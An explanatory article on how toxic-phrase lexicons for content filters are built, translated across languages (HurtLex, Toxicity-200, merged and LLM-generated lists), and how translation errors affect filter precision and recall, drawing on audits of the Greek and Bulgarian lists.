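# Translated lists of toxic words: how they are made, what errors they contain, and what those errors do to safety filters

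## What is a toxic-phrase lexicon, and how does a filter use it?

A toxic-phrase lexicon is a list of words and short phrases that people treat as signs of insult, hate, obscenity or abuse. A filter flags any text that contains an entry from the list. Internet companies were filtering swearwords this way in the 1990s, and developers of language models and translation systems now use lists to screen far larger amounts of text. Lists exist mainly for a few languages. To cover more, researchers often translate a seed list, which is an original list in one language. Any mistake in the translation goes into every filter that uses the new list. Two multilingual lists that come up often in this work are Toxicity-200, which professional translators made for Meta from an English seed list, and HurtLex, which began as an Italian list.

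*A survey on multi-lingual offensive language detection*, by Mnassri, Farahbakhsh and colleagues, notes that researchers share no single definition of offensive language or hate speech, though they usually use "hate speech" more narrowly, for attacks on people because of race, religion, gender or the like. List makers therefore decide for themselves what to include. The lists in *No Language Left Behind* (2022), Meta's report on a translation system for some 200 languages, contain common profanities, frequent insults, pornographic terms, some hate speech and some bullying expressions. They also contain names of body parts that people associate with sex, "vulgar or not", including words that doctors and biology teachers need.

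Each item on a list is called an entry. Most entries in Meta's lists are one to three words long. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), a study of how to search the training data of language models, gives the same range for Weaponized Words, a lexicon that covers more than 137 languages. It gives a range of one to five words for the widely used "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words".

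An entry may be a lemma, which is the dictionary form of a word ("idiot"), or an inflected form, such as the plural ("idiots"). Polish and Czech words have many more inflected forms than English words, which is the main reason lists differ so much in length. The median list in Meta's collection has 143 entries, while the Polish one has 2,004 and the Czech one has 2,534. A long list may therefore contain no more insults than a short one. Some researchers want only lemmas. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine standard lexicons into 21,263 candidate entries and removed the plurals, which makes sense for a study of how word meanings change. A filter that matches words exactly would miss every plural if it used such a list.

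### Exact matching

The simplest way to use a list is exact matching, in which the software flags a text when it contains a listed word or phrase as written. For example, if the list contains "ass", the software flags the text "The bass player was an ass."

1. The software changes all letters to lower case, so that a capital at the start of a sentence does not hide a match.
2. It splits the text at spaces and punctuation, which gives six pieces: the, bass, player, was, an, ass.
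3. It compares each piece with the one-word entries, and each run of neighbouring pieces with the longer entries.
4. It counts the matches and flags the text if there are enough of them.

The sixth piece matches and the second does not, because "bass" as a whole differs from "ass". This is called whole-word matching. Under the rule in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022), an entry counts only if it has a space, punctuation or the edge of the sentence on each side, so "ass" does not match "bass" or "assistant". Substring matching skips the second step and looks for the letters anywhere, so it finds "ass" in both "bass" and "classical". In 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word, and programmers still call this kind of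 error the Scunthorpe problem.

Whole-word matching fixes that problem but leaves others. After the software converts text to lower case, it cannot distinguish the name Dick from the vulgar noun. It also misses deliberate misspellings such as "naz1" unless the list includes them.

The second step also depends on the writing system marking where words end. For Chinese, Burmese and three other languages, *No Language Left Behind* instead used SentencePiece, a program that splits text into common strings, which may not be words. In their later translation study, Costa-jussà and colleagues excluded 27 languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Thai, because even SentencePiece did not separate the words well enough.

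The person who sets up the filter decides how many matches are enough to flag a text. *The Constant in HATE* (2024), a study of Reddit discussions in six languages, counted a comment as toxic if it contained even one listed word. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a small language model, mainly for German, whose developers cleaned its training data with German and English lists of bad words. They discarded a document only when the share of profane words passed a threshold, so a long page with one swearword stayed in.

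### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless text that the filter flags, and a false negative is a toxic text that it lets through. Two measures summarise the filter's results: precision, the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and recall, the share of toxic texts that the filter flags.

Meta's researchers tested their English list on short comments from Jigsaw, a public dataset of comments that human raters had labelled for toxicity. In the test set, 13.8% of the comments were toxic. The table converts the published percentages into rounded counts per 1,000 comments.

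| | Flag at one match | Flag at two different matches |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 99 | 27 |
| Toxic but not flagged (false negatives) | 39 | 111 |
| Harmless but flagged (false positives) | 58 | 4 |
| Harmless and not flagged | 804 | 858 |
| Precision | 62.8% | 88.1% |
| Recall | 71.4% | 19.7% |

Requiring a second match removes nearly all the false positives but lets most of the toxic comments through. The better setting depends on the task. Meta's researchers wanted precision when cleaning the parallel texts used to train their translation system, so they looked for sentence pairs in which one side had several more toxic items than the other. *The Constant in HATE* prioritizes recall because its threads were to be read closely and the harmless ones could be discarded later.

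Precision also depends on how common toxic text is. The one-match filter wrongly flags 6.6% of harmless comments. If the same filter kept that rate and its recall on a site where only 1% of comments are toxic, out of 1,000 comments it would catch about 7 of the 10 toxic ones and flag about 65 harmless ones. Its precision would fall to roughly 10%.

Published error rates also need careful reading, because researchers divide by different totals. In their translation study, Costa-jussà and colleagues report false negatives below 3% in all eight translation directions that they checked by hand. They asked native speakers how many of the sentences that the lists had not flagged contained an unlisted form of a listed word. In French, 8 out of 276 did. This rate is a share of the unflagged sentences, and it leaves out insults that were never on the list in any form. The English filter in the table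 misses 28.5% of toxic comments, yet these missed comments make up less than 5% of what it leaves unflagged. The low rates are therefore good evidence that the lists contain most of the inflected forms they need, but weak evidence about recall.

### Toxic words and toxic sentences

Exact matching can only find toxicity that a word or phrase carries by itself, which linguists call lexical toxicity. Much abuse is contextual, meaning that its toxicity comes from the whole sentence and the situation in which someone says it. *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024), a study of toxic speech in 30 languages, gives the example "it would be a shame if something happened to your family", a threat made entirely of ordinary words. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026), a paper on veiled abuse of women, says that word cues that help software find open hate speech may not help it find the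 implicit kind.

The *MuTox* experiment gives some idea of how much this matters. Annotators listened to short recordings and marked the toxic ones. The researchers then transcribed the recordings by machine and ran the transcripts through ETOX, Meta's detector based on the Toxicity-200 lists. Its recall was above 0.8 for profanity, but it did much worse on hate speech and threats of violence, which speakers can express without swearwords. Across all the English test recordings, its precision was 0.40 and its recall was 0.31, well below the figures for written comments in the table. Part of that gap may come from speech recognition errors or different instructions to the annotators, so veiled abuse may not explain all of it.

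*Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, points out that hate speech doesn't always contain explicit words, and that explicit words also appear in text that isn't hate speech. Many words have several meanings, only one of which is offensive. An entry like "prick" is context-dependent, meaning it is offensive in some uses and harmless in others. A plain list has no place to record the difference, and Franzese and colleagues say this is why such lists produce so many false alarms. Their example is "snowflake", which is now also a political insult.

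*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can reliably detect toxicity from "bad words" in isolation. The *MuTox* results fit that view for threats and veiled hatred, but the claim seems too strong for swearing, where the list found most of what the annotators had marked.

### What people use lists for

Moderators of forums, games and chat services use toxic-word lists to block or mask posts. Developers of language models use them to clean training data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found several filtering approaches, including trained toxicity classifiers and "rule-based" methods such as word lists. Translation researchers use the lists to check machine translations for added toxicity, which is offensive wording with no counterpart in the source.

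Lists also help researchers choose texts for human annotation, because toxic sentences are rare and a random sample would contain few. For 28 of its languages, *MuTox* selected part of its material by list matches and took at most 200 sentences per entry, so that one common swearword could not fill the sample.

Finally, researchers score models by the share of their output that contains a match. In the translation study, Costa-jussà and colleagues had one model translate 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages and found matches in 0% to 5% of the translations, depending on the language. They had already removed languages with higher rates because they considered those lists faulty. The score therefore depends on the quality of the list as well as the model's output.

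### Why lists survive beside trained classifiers

The usual alternative to a list is a trained classifier, a program that learns from examples people have labelled as toxic or harmless. Lists are less accurate than classifiers, but people still use them for other reasons. In *MuTox*, a classifier working on transcripts had an average F1 score (a single number combining precision and recall) of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the list-based ETOX.

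One reason to use a list is the shortage of labelled examples. *Apertus* (2025), which introduces a multilingual language model, trained toxicity filters for nine large languages, including English, Chinese and Polish. A list needs no labelled examples, only someone who knows the language to write down its insults.

Newer classifiers have narrowed this advantage. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) presents OmniTOX, a classifier for 1,600 languages. It works on sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning in much the same way in any language, so it can judge languages for which it has seen no labelled examples. Its developers had test data for only 30 languages. On average, it scored a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one about 86% of the time in those languages, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure ranged from 66% to 97% across languages. The developers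 write that its performance in the other 1,570 or so "remains unvalidated".

Matching text against a list also takes little computation. It needs no training and runs on any computer. OmniTOX is small too, and its developers trained it in about five minutes, but only after a much larger model had turned every sentence into numbers. Repeating that step for billions of web pages takes a lot of computation.

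A lexicon is also transparent, because anyone can see which entry caused a flag and delete it. *MuTox* checked the English matches entry by entry and found that 59 of the 110 entries that matched anything had a precision above 0.4. Variants of the two most common English swearwords did best, at over 0.8. Mild insults like "stupid" and "fool" matched often and were usually wrong, which lowered the precision of the whole list. Deleting two or three entries would remove many of those false alarms. A trained classifier has no comparable part that a user could remove, and *No Language Left Behind* also raised the concern that classifiers wrongly link the language of under-represented groups with toxicity.

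Some developers combine word lists with classifiers. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a system for moderating game chat whose two neural classifiers both missed rare swearwords in non-Latin scripts. To fix this, the developers relied on labelled chat messages to find words that appeared in toxic messages at least 80% of the time but that both classifiers had let through, and they added those words to a multilingual list.

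For most languages, nobody has comments labelled for toxicity, which makes lists attractive to use but also hard to check. Meta's researchers had no labelled comments for their 200 languages, so they machine-translated the English ones to test their lists outside English. They acknowledge that translation can itself change how toxic a comment is.

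## How is an offensive word list carried from one language to others, and why?

### Why people translate lists

Speakers of a language can list its insults without starting from English. Sjöbergh and Araki (2008), in *A Multi-Lingual Dictionary of Dirty Words*, collected about 3,200 words in several languages, with the most in English. But Wiegand and Ruppenhofer (2021), in *Exploiting Emojis for Abusive Language Detection*, could still name only a few lists of abusive words in languages other than English.

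Labelled examples are scarce in the same languages. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the difficulty of detecting toxicity across languages to the shortage of training data. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes detection outside English as less mature. *Cross-lingual Offensive Language Detection* (2024), a review of the field, presents multilingual word lists as one way to work around this shortage, because they connect languages with plenty of data to languages with little.

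Another reason to translate a list is cost. Wiegand and Ruppenhofer call translation cheap because it needs only the English original. Researchers can instead derive a list automatically from text in the language itself, but the best-known method for English needs a hand-labelled base list and dictionaries that record how negative each word is. Wiegand and Ruppenhofer rebuilt that method for German but could not do so for Portuguese, because nobody had made the necessary dictionaries.

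Meta's researchers also wanted similar coverage in every language. They were measuring added toxicity, which requires one list for the source language and another for the target language. Suppose the software correctly translates an English sentence containing "moron" into Czech. If the Czech list has the Czech word but the English list lacks "moron", the toxicity check will wrongly count the translation as added toxicity. Translating a single English list into all the other languages is an obvious way to keep such gaps small.

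People carry lists across languages in four main ways: machine translation of single entries, translation of chosen senses, professional translation with notes, and merging or generating lists. The methods differ mainly in how much information about the intended meaning accompanies each word.

### Machine translation of single entries

The cheapest method is machine translation (MT), which is translation by software. A programmer sends each English entry to an MT system and saves whatever it returns in the new list.

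A machine translation system normally relies on the surrounding words to choose between meanings. A list entry has no surrounding words, and nothing in the input shows that it came from a list of insults, so the system may translate "ass" as the word for donkey. It also tends to return only one form of a word, while a Polish or Czech filter needs many.

Few developers have published a description of a word list they made by translation. One example is *washyourmouthoutwithsoap*, a free software package created in October 2018 by the GitHub developer thisandagain and last changed in February 2022. Its English list derives from one that Google used in a project called "What Do You Love". A script sends the English words to Google Translate and builds lists for 53 other languages, from Belarusian to Zulu. The developer does not mention any check of these lists by people who speak the languages.

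Wiegand and Ruppenhofer needed a translated list to compare with their own method, so they used Google Translate to translate an English lexicon of about 2,500 abusive words into German and Portuguese. In the German version, 33% of the entries were still in English, because Google Translate had returned the original word for insults that have no German counterpart, such as an American slur for Spanish speakers. German posts seldom contain these English words, so the entries catch almost nothing, though they probably cause few false alarms either.

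Emotion researchers took the same shortcut earlier. The NRC Emotion Lexicon links 14,182 English words to emotions such as anger, and its makers extended it to other languages by automatic translation. *SELF & FEIL* (2021) describes how much hand correction went into a Finnish version.

A small test of translation into English also gives reason for caution. For *Detection and Analysis of Offensive Online Content in Hausa Language* (2023), researchers entered common offensive terms from Hausa, a major West African language, into Google Translate. At best, the output gave the literal meaning without the offence. The test covered only a sample of terms, and machine translation has improved since.

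Wiegand and Ruppenhofer's 2021 experiment still seems to be the best-documented case of putting an English list straight through machine translation. Recent training-data pipelines add little evidence on this method because their developers got their words or filters elsewhere. *From Data to Device*, for example, used ready-made lists.

### Translation by sense: HurtLex

HurtLex translates senses, the separate meanings of a word, instead of the bare word. The linguist Tullio De Mauro compiled its Italian seed list, *Le parole per ferire* ("words to hurt"), in 2016 for a committee of the Italian Chamber of Deputies on intolerance, racism and hate. The list includes slurs, words that carry stereotypes, and neutral words that people use as insults. Animals, plants and occupations make up about 19% of it, and ethnic slurs about 4%. Choosing the right sense matters a great deal for such a list,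 because a word like "donkey" can be an insult or just the name of an animal.

Bassignana, Basile and Patti (2018), in *Hurtlex*, describe how they turned it into a multilingual lexicon:

1. They extracted 1,138 items. Some appeared in several categories, so only 1,082 were different. They dropped 10 that belonged to idioms, such as "coccodrillo" (crocodile) from "crocodile tears", which left 1,072 lemmas, or dictionary forms.
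2. They recorded whether each lemma was a noun, verb or adjective. A lexical database gave the answer for 59.2% of them, and the researchers labelled the rest by hand. Counting a lemma once for each part of speech raised the total to 1,156.
3. They looked the lemmas up in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary and network of concepts, and retrieved all their senses.
4. Human experts labelled each sense according to how offensive it was.
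5. The researchers discarded the harmless senses and retrieved the words that BabelNet gives for the remaining ones in other languages.

BabelNet makes the last step possible because it links words from many languages to the same concept. The researchers found definitions there for only 71.1% of the lemmas. The rest had no BabelNet concept linking them to foreign words, so this method could not translate them.

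The Italian word "finocchio", for example, has at least three senses in BabelNet, which the experts labelled in a pilot round as "not offensive", "neutral" or "offensive". Bassignana and colleagues later made a "conservative" and an "inclusive" version of HurtLex. The last two columns of the table are inferred from their rules for building each version.

| Sense of "finocchio" | Pilot label | In the conservative list? | In the inclusive list? |
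|---|---|---|---|
| A station on Line C of the Rome Metro | Not offensive | No | No |
| Fennel, the vegetable | Neutral | No | Probably |
| An insult for an openly gay man | Offensive | Yes | Yes |

A machine translation system given only "finocchio" would most likely return the word for fennel. Using the third sense, the researchers could retrieve the anti-gay insults in other languages that the list is meant to include.

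The classification in the fennel row is only probable because the researchers changed the labels after the pilot, splitting "neutral" into two. One new label, "not literally pejorative", is for senses that become insults through metaphor or a similar shift, and fennel seems to belong there. The other, "negative connotation", is for senses like the main meaning of "criminal", which is clearly negative but not necessarily a term of abuse. The conservative list contains only translations of the "offensive" senses, and the inclusive list adds translations of both new classes. Each list covers 53 languages.

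The inclusive rule assumes that a metaphor works in other languages too, but the Italian use of "fennel" as an insult is a good reason to doubt that. The insult may date from the Middle Ages, when people are said to have associated the plant with the burning of gay men at the stake. English speakers don't make this association, so if the inclusive list does contain the fennel sense, its English version includes a harmless word.

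The labels were also hard to apply. In the pilot, two experts labelled 200 senses and agreed on 87.6% of them. Two other experts then used the finer labels and agreed on 61%. Agreement usually falls when people have more labels to choose from, so the drop alone does not mean that the second pair worked less carefully. It is more worrying that 43% of their disagreements were between "not offensive" and "not literally pejorative", because that choice decided whether a sense's translations entered the inclusive list or were left out altogether. These disagreements affected about 17% of all the senses they labelled. In about another 10%, the experts were divided between "negative connotation" and "offensive", which decided whether the translations entered the conservative list. Bassignana and colleagues do not report how they settled these disputes.

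The experts labelled the senses of the Italian words before the automatic translation, and the researchers describe no review of the resulting words in the 53 languages. The University of Turin, where the researchers work, calls the translation "semi-automatic", which is accurate if it means that people labelled the Italian words and the translation itself was automatic.

BabelNet can supply a bad translation even for the right sense. *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes PROF, a small lexicon built the same way from an English seed list of 50 profanities. For some concepts BabelNet had only the English word, and for others it had a literal translation that no speaker uses. It translated the English vulgarism "piece of tail" as "pezzo di coda", which is nonsense in Italian. The results were therefore filtered, and native speakers removed anything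 that was not clearly profane and added missing words, four on average. The final lists have 48 entries for Spanish, 44 for French, 42 for Italian and only 19 for German.

*Identifying Offensive Expressions of Opinion in Context* (2021) describes another lexicon, MOL, and an attempt to record ambiguity in the seed list itself. The list has 1,000 Portuguese expressions taken from 7,000 social media comments. Three annotators marked each expression as offensive in any context or only in some, and the list was then translated into English. The labels should help a translator, but they describe Portuguese usage. An expression that is always offensive in Portuguese may have an English translation that is harmless in some contexts.

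### Professional translation with notes: Toxicity-200

For Toxicity-200, Meta paid professional translators and gave them notes on what each English entry meant. The researchers revised the form that the translators filled in several times. In the latest version, each entry came with:

- its domain, such as slurs, sex-related terms or abbreviations;
- its part of speech;
- a pointer to a dictionary definition of the word in its toxic sense;
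- its register, such as slang, vulgar or formal.

The definition alone is enough to rule out "donkey" as a translation of "ass". The register helps in choosing among words for the same body part, since most languages have a medical, a childish and a vulgar one.

The form also had room for entries that an English list cannot supply, such as the separate inflections of a word in languages that have many. If a translation was ambiguous, the instructions suggested replacing it with a short phrase that was much more likely to be toxic. In English, for instance, "you prick" might replace "prick". A filter with that entry would ignore "needle prick" but also miss "what a prick".

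Some English entries have no equivalent in the other language, but Meta's researchers found that translators sometimes tried to translate every entry "at all costs". The researchers therefore asked translators to state first whether a direct equivalent existed, to remind them that they could leave a line empty. They also introduced a one-hour training session, which they describe as one of their latest measures, so some translators may have worked without it.

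Translators could use a separate part of the form to suggest up to about forty common insults with no close English equivalent, and they had to explain or describe each one. Inflected forms did not count toward the limit, but translators were instructed to leave out rare and archaic forms. They could also include deliberate misspellings, though these were not requested.

The limit of forty was a compromise: Meta's researchers write that unrestricted additions produced noise, while restrictions produced friction. The additions also work against the aim of similar coverage, because each local insult makes a list more useful in its own language but has no matching entry in the English list. When such a word appears in a translation, the software may count it as added toxicity even if the English sentence was just as rude in different words.

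Finally, a second translator could review the list, comment on it and suggest more entries. This is the only method so far that included a planned review by a second speaker of the target language. The researchers do not say how many lists were reviewed this way, but they do say that translators and consultants were easier to find for some languages than for others, so the quality of the checking probably varied as well.

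The finished lists average 271 entries, with a median of 143, and range from 36 to 6,078. Inflection explains much of the length of the longest lists. The 36-entry list is harder to explain, since its translator could suggest forty local items in addition to translations from English. That language may lack equivalents for most of the seed list, or the translator may have had little time or found the task unpleasant. Native speakers who later examined some of the lists found errors, and other researchers have since published corrected editions.

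Professional translators get far more information than a bare machine translation request provides, but their lists still start from what Americans consider offensive. The first drafts of almost all the lists were translations from mostly American English, and the local additions came later.

### Merging lists and generating new entries

When a language already has several lists, the easiest way to get a longer one is to combine them. TextDetox's *Multilingual Toxic Lexicon* (2024) was made this way. TextDetox is a competition in which research teams build software that rewrites toxic sentences in neutral language. For the 2024 round, the organisers compiled word lists in nine languages: English, Russian, Ukrainian, Spanish, German, Amharic, Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. According to TextDetox's description of its sources, they took existing lists for seven of these and supplied the Amharic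 and Arabic ones themselves. They then added the words from Toxicity-200 for every language. In 2025 they announced an extension to Italian, French, Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese and Tatar, although the 2024 lists already included Hindi.

The organisers credit the makers of the original lists but describe no review of the entries. If a filter flags a text at one match, the merged list makes it flag every text that any of the original lists would have flagged. The filter therefore catches at least as many toxic texts as it would with any one of the original lists, and wrongly flags at least as many harmless ones.

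Merging also makes errors harder to trace. The published sample of the Amharic list contains a few entries written in Ethiopic script that sound like English when read aloud. One sounds like "finger", and others are forms of an English anti-gay slur, including one with an Amharic plural ending. These entries may have come from Toxicity-200, since most of its lists began as translations from English, or they may be loanwords that Amharic speakers use. The file is a single column of words with no record of their sources, so readers can't tell from it which explanation is right.

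Other projects have also reused Meta's lists. *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* (2022) merged them with lists of offensive words that its own annotators wrote for 17 languages, and used the result to filter a large collection of text in Indian languages. Filtering with the merged lists cut the collection from 23.1 billion to 20.9 billion tokens (words or parts of words). *Pretraining Language Models Using Translationese* (2024) followed the same procedure with an extended version of Meta's lists. It also used software to respell the list in Latin letters for 17 languages, since many people type Indian languages that way.

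If a translator had entered one wrong Hindi word in Meta's original list, that word could now be in the TextDetox lexicon, in the filter for the Indian text collection and in the later project, where it would appear in two spellings. If Meta deleted the word from its own file, these copies would remain.

The largest merged lists come from volunteers. *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2* is an attempt to continue a list that its original owner, the photo agency Shutterstock, no longer maintains. Its compiler combined many lists from around the web into one with more than 50,000 words in 75 languages. The English file has 12,996 entries, while the file for Tetum, a language of Timor, has 11 and the file for Klingon, a fictional language, has 33. The compiler says native speakers need to review the lists.

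Two of the compiler's rules affect how errors spread. For languages that use other scripts, the files also include the words in plain Latin letters, so a mistaken entry may appear twice. The compiler also removed every word in the English file from the files for other languages. This should remove many of the untranslated words that Wiegand and Ruppenhofer found in German. But it also removes any real German insult that is spelled the same as an English entry, so a filter that uses only the German file would miss it.

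Agreement between several lists counts as confirmation that a word belongs on them only if different people compiled the lists independently. When one list contains another, or both come from the same English original, the same mistake can appear in both.

Language models can now produce new entries in bulk. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) introduces ToxicDict, a dictionary of 31,783 words in eight languages, built to find harmful applications among the chatbots that people publish online. Its 14 categories include gambling, politics and web links as well as hate and profanity. The първи entries came from the app stores' rules and from public lists, among them the older "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then suggested further words and translated English and Chinese entries into the other languages.

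A language model has an advantage over ordinary machine translation because a user can supply a definition with the word and ask for an insult of the same force. The ToxicDict paper reports a more general instruction, to keep the characteristics and nuances of each target language as far as possible. It mentions no definitions and no check by native speakers. GPT-4o both extended the lists and translated them, so a poor suggestion in English could have led to poor entries in several other languages.

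The researchers looked for errors once the dictionary was in use. They searched the applications' descriptions and instructions for its words and examined the ones that matched most often. If a frequent word usually appeared without any other ToxicDict word nearby, it became a candidate for a list of words to ignore. This procedure would probably catch a translation that had turned an insult into a common everyday word. It is less likely to catch a rare wrong word, or any error in a language with few applications, because neither would match often enough to be examined. A common insult that people use on its own could also become a candidate.

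*Explain the Flag* (2026) uses a language model without translating any words. It collects derogatory terms for English, French and Greek from Wiktionary, a dictionary that volunteers write online, so each word comes from a dictionary entry in its own language. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from Anthropic, filtered the English and French candidates under human supervision, and people reviewed a sample of 10% of the entries. Human experts did all the filtering for Greek. The final vocabularies contain 3,904 English terms, 1,644 French ones and 288 Greek ones. Part of that difference comes from Wiktionary, which supplied 11,310 English candidates and only 965 Greek ones.

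## What errors does translation put into the list?

Translation errors stay on a list until someone who speaks the language checks it. Speakers of Greek, Bulgarian and Czech have checked HurtLex, and all found many bad entries. HurtLex should have fewer errors than a list translated word by word, because its makers chose which senses of each word to translate.

### Why single words are hard to translate

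Without context, translation can turn "ass" into a donkey, and the people who check the list afterwards face the same problem. Osenova (2024), in *On a Hurtlex resource for Bulgarian*, reports having to work with "words without senses and contextualizing examples". One entry was the Bulgarian word for pumpkin, which is also a rude word for a person's head. Its category was "plants", and a checker couldn't tell from that whether the word belonged on a list of insults.

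Slang is also rare in the text used to train machine translation systems. These systems need parallel text (sentences paired with their translations), and *Redefining Machine Translation on Social Network Services with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that parallel text from social media is hard to obtain and often poor. A system trained on few examples of a slang term tends to translate it literally. In *SlangDIT* (2025), a test of slang translation from English into Chinese, all the models in one comparison treated "Annie Oakley" as a person's name. Oakley was an American sharpshooter, but the speaker was using her name as slang, and a Chinese reader who had never heard of her would miss the meaning.

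Many insults are compounds or fixed phrases, and software often translates them word by word. "Pudding head" is an old English term for a fool. Stamou, Alexiou and colleagues (2022), in *Cleansing and expanding the HURTLEX(EL) with a multidimensional categorization of offensive words*, found it in the Greek HurtLex as the Greek words for "pudding" and "head", which mean nothing together. Osenova found "apple parquet" and "tomahawk business" in the Bulgarian version. The second is probably a literal translation of "hatchet job", an English term for a malicious verbal attack, because the Bulgarian word for "business" here also means "job". HurtLex began in Italian, so these entries suggest that some translations came through English words in BabelNet, the multilingual network that supplied them.

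Translation software can pick the right words and still get the grammar wrong. An English adjective has one form, but a Greek adjective must match its noun in gender, number and case. In the Greek HurtLex, the adjective in an entry for "sexual assault" had the wrong ending for its feminine noun. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026), which covers English tweets translated into Polish, guards against such errors by explicitly instructing the language model to get gender agreement and case endings right.

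The best figures on how often single-word translation fails come from emotion research. The NRC Emotion Lexicon's creators used Google Translate in 2017 to produce its versions in other languages. *The LiLaH Emotion Lexicon of Croatian, Dutch and Slovene* (Ljubešić, Markov and colleagues, 2020) describes how native speakers then corrected three of these versions. They could see which emotions each English word was supposed to express, and they translated only the senses that fitted. The table gives the share of entries they left alone, extended with further translations, or replaced completely. The Dutch translator corrected only the emotion words.

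| Entries | Kept | Extended | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian, emotion words | 45.9% | 22.7% | 31.5% |
| Croatian, neutral words | 54.8% | 16.5% | 28.7% |
| Slovene, emotion words | 31.0% | 7.8% | 61.2% |
| Slovene, neutral words | 35.9% | 7.2% | 56.9% |
| Dutch, emotion words | 68.2% | 19.1% | 12.7% |

Emotion words needed more correction than neutral ones, which fits the researchers' view that they are harder for machines to translate. But neutral words needed nearly as much, so much of the trouble seems to come from translating any word on its own. The figures also depend on the translator. Croatian and Slovene are closely related, yet the Slovene translator replaced about twice as many entries as the Croatian one, and part of that difference may be due to strictness. Most of these words are ordinary dictionary vocabulary. Slang insults are probably translated less accurately,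 though machine translation has improved since 2017.

### Five kinds of bad entry

Five kinds of error reach a finished list. The first four examples in the table come from the Greek HurtLex. The last comes from Costa-jussà and colleagues, who saw it in machine translations of whole sentences.

| Kind of error | Example | What a filter with exact matching does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sense | The word for mozzarella | Flags harmless text and misses the insult |
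| Literal nonsense | "Pudding head", word by word | Matches almost nothing |
| Untranslated word | "Eurasia's griffon", with "griffon" left in Latin letters | Matches almost nothing |
| Broken grammar | "Sexual assault" with the wrong adjective ending | Misses the phrase when people write it correctly |
| Changed force | "Queer" translated as *marica*, a Spanish and Catalan slur for a gay man | Flags a much harsher or milder word than the original |

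The mozzarella entry correctly translates the name of the cheese. In Italian the word can also mock a weak or listless person, which is probably why it entered HurtLex, but Greek speakers don't use it that way. The griffon entry probably has a similar history. The Eurasian griffon is a vulture, and Italians call greedy people vultures. At some point the insult became the name of a species, and then only half of that name ended up in the Greek list.

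Translation can make a word more or less offensive. If the translation is too strong, the list gains an insult that its makers did not intend, which does a filter little harm. A translation that is too weak does more harm. For example, if a vulgar word for a body part becomes the medical term, the filter flags people who discuss their health and lets the vulgar word through. Google Translate also weakened the Hausa insults that researchers tried.

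Some of these errors do much more damage than others, so the number of bad entries is a poor guide to how a filter will behave. A hundred phrases like "apple parquet" would flag almost no text, and the only harm is that the list lacks the intended insults. One common phrase can do far more harm. For example, Osenova found the Bulgarian for "with the exception of" on the list, and a filter that used that phrase would flag news reports, contracts and recipes.

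Professional translators make mistakes too. Costa-jussà and colleagues say the possible biases in Meta's lists include translation errors and the narrow range of cultural backgrounds among the available translators.

### The Greek check

Stamou and colleagues carried out the most detailed check of a HurtLex version. They wanted a clean dictionary of offensive Greek words and started from all 3,114 entries in the Greek list. Two linguists first agreed on which entries were plainly wrong. They removed 971 and kept 2,143, or 69%, and they gave these counts for what they found:

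| Reason for removal | Entries |
|---|---|
| Foreign word, in English or French | 384 |
| Greek word combined with a foreign one | 33 |
| Meaningless phrase | about 194 |
| Wrongly formed word | 23 |
| Wrong agreement between words | 46 |
| Another form of a word already on the list | 298 |
| Archaic word | 37 |

The counts add up to 1,015, which is 44 more than the number of entries removed. The real gap is wider, because at this stage the annotators also removed words they all considered harmless, such as mozzarella. Stamou and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that some entries fell under two headings, such as a meaningless phrase that contained a foreign word.

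Only the first five rows of the table, about 680 entries or 22% of the list, are strictly translation errors. The 298 repeated forms are a fault only in a dictionary, and anyone using the cleaned Greek list for exact matching would have to add them back.

Four linguistics undergraduates then judged the remaining 2,143 entries. Working separately, they labelled each word as offensive in any context, offensive in some contexts, or not offensive. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The group then wrote more detailed rules and revised them over three rounds of discussion. One rule covers the names of animals that Greeks associate with ugliness or dirt, such as the seal and the pig, which are insults when applied to a person. When the four labelled the words again, agreement rose to 0.96. The final list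 includes only the 737 words that all four accepted, of which 448 are offensive in any context and 289 in some contexts.

This second stage removed 1,406 entries, more than the first. The unanimity rule can't explain many of these removals, because the annotators seldom disagreed (kappa of 0.96). They also defined offence broadly, with categories that cover "medieval", "nouveau riche" and "narcissism", which most people would not expect on a list of insults. Even so, only 24% of the original entries survived. In Greek, real words that people don't consider insulting were therefore a bigger problem than mangled ones.

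Some of those words were on the list by design, because the inclusive version of HurtLex accepts words that offend only through metaphor or association. Stamou and colleagues give no separate results for the conservative version, which might have done better. The final judgements also come from a small group of annotators, all women aged 20 to 60 with middle to high education and none from a marginalised group. The rise in agreement from 0.77 to 0.96 shows that the annotators had learned to apply the same rules, but other Greek speakers might still judge the words differently.

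### The Bulgarian and Czech checks

Osenova's Bulgarian project started with 2,865 entries and had cut them to 1,370 by publication. Many of the lost entries were merged duplicates rather than translation errors, because the original list often had several forms of one word, or the same word with and without a capital letter. Osenova does not report how many entries she merged and how many were wrong.

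A linguist then reviewed the remaining entries, using the labels "Ready", "To check" and "Irrelevant". "Ready" means that the linguist easily recognised the word or phrase as offensive. At publication, 817 entries had that label. The other 553 were irrelevant or waiting for a decision, and Osenova planned to check even the "Ready" ones again. The irrelevant entries stayed in the database because many ordinary words can become offensive in some context.

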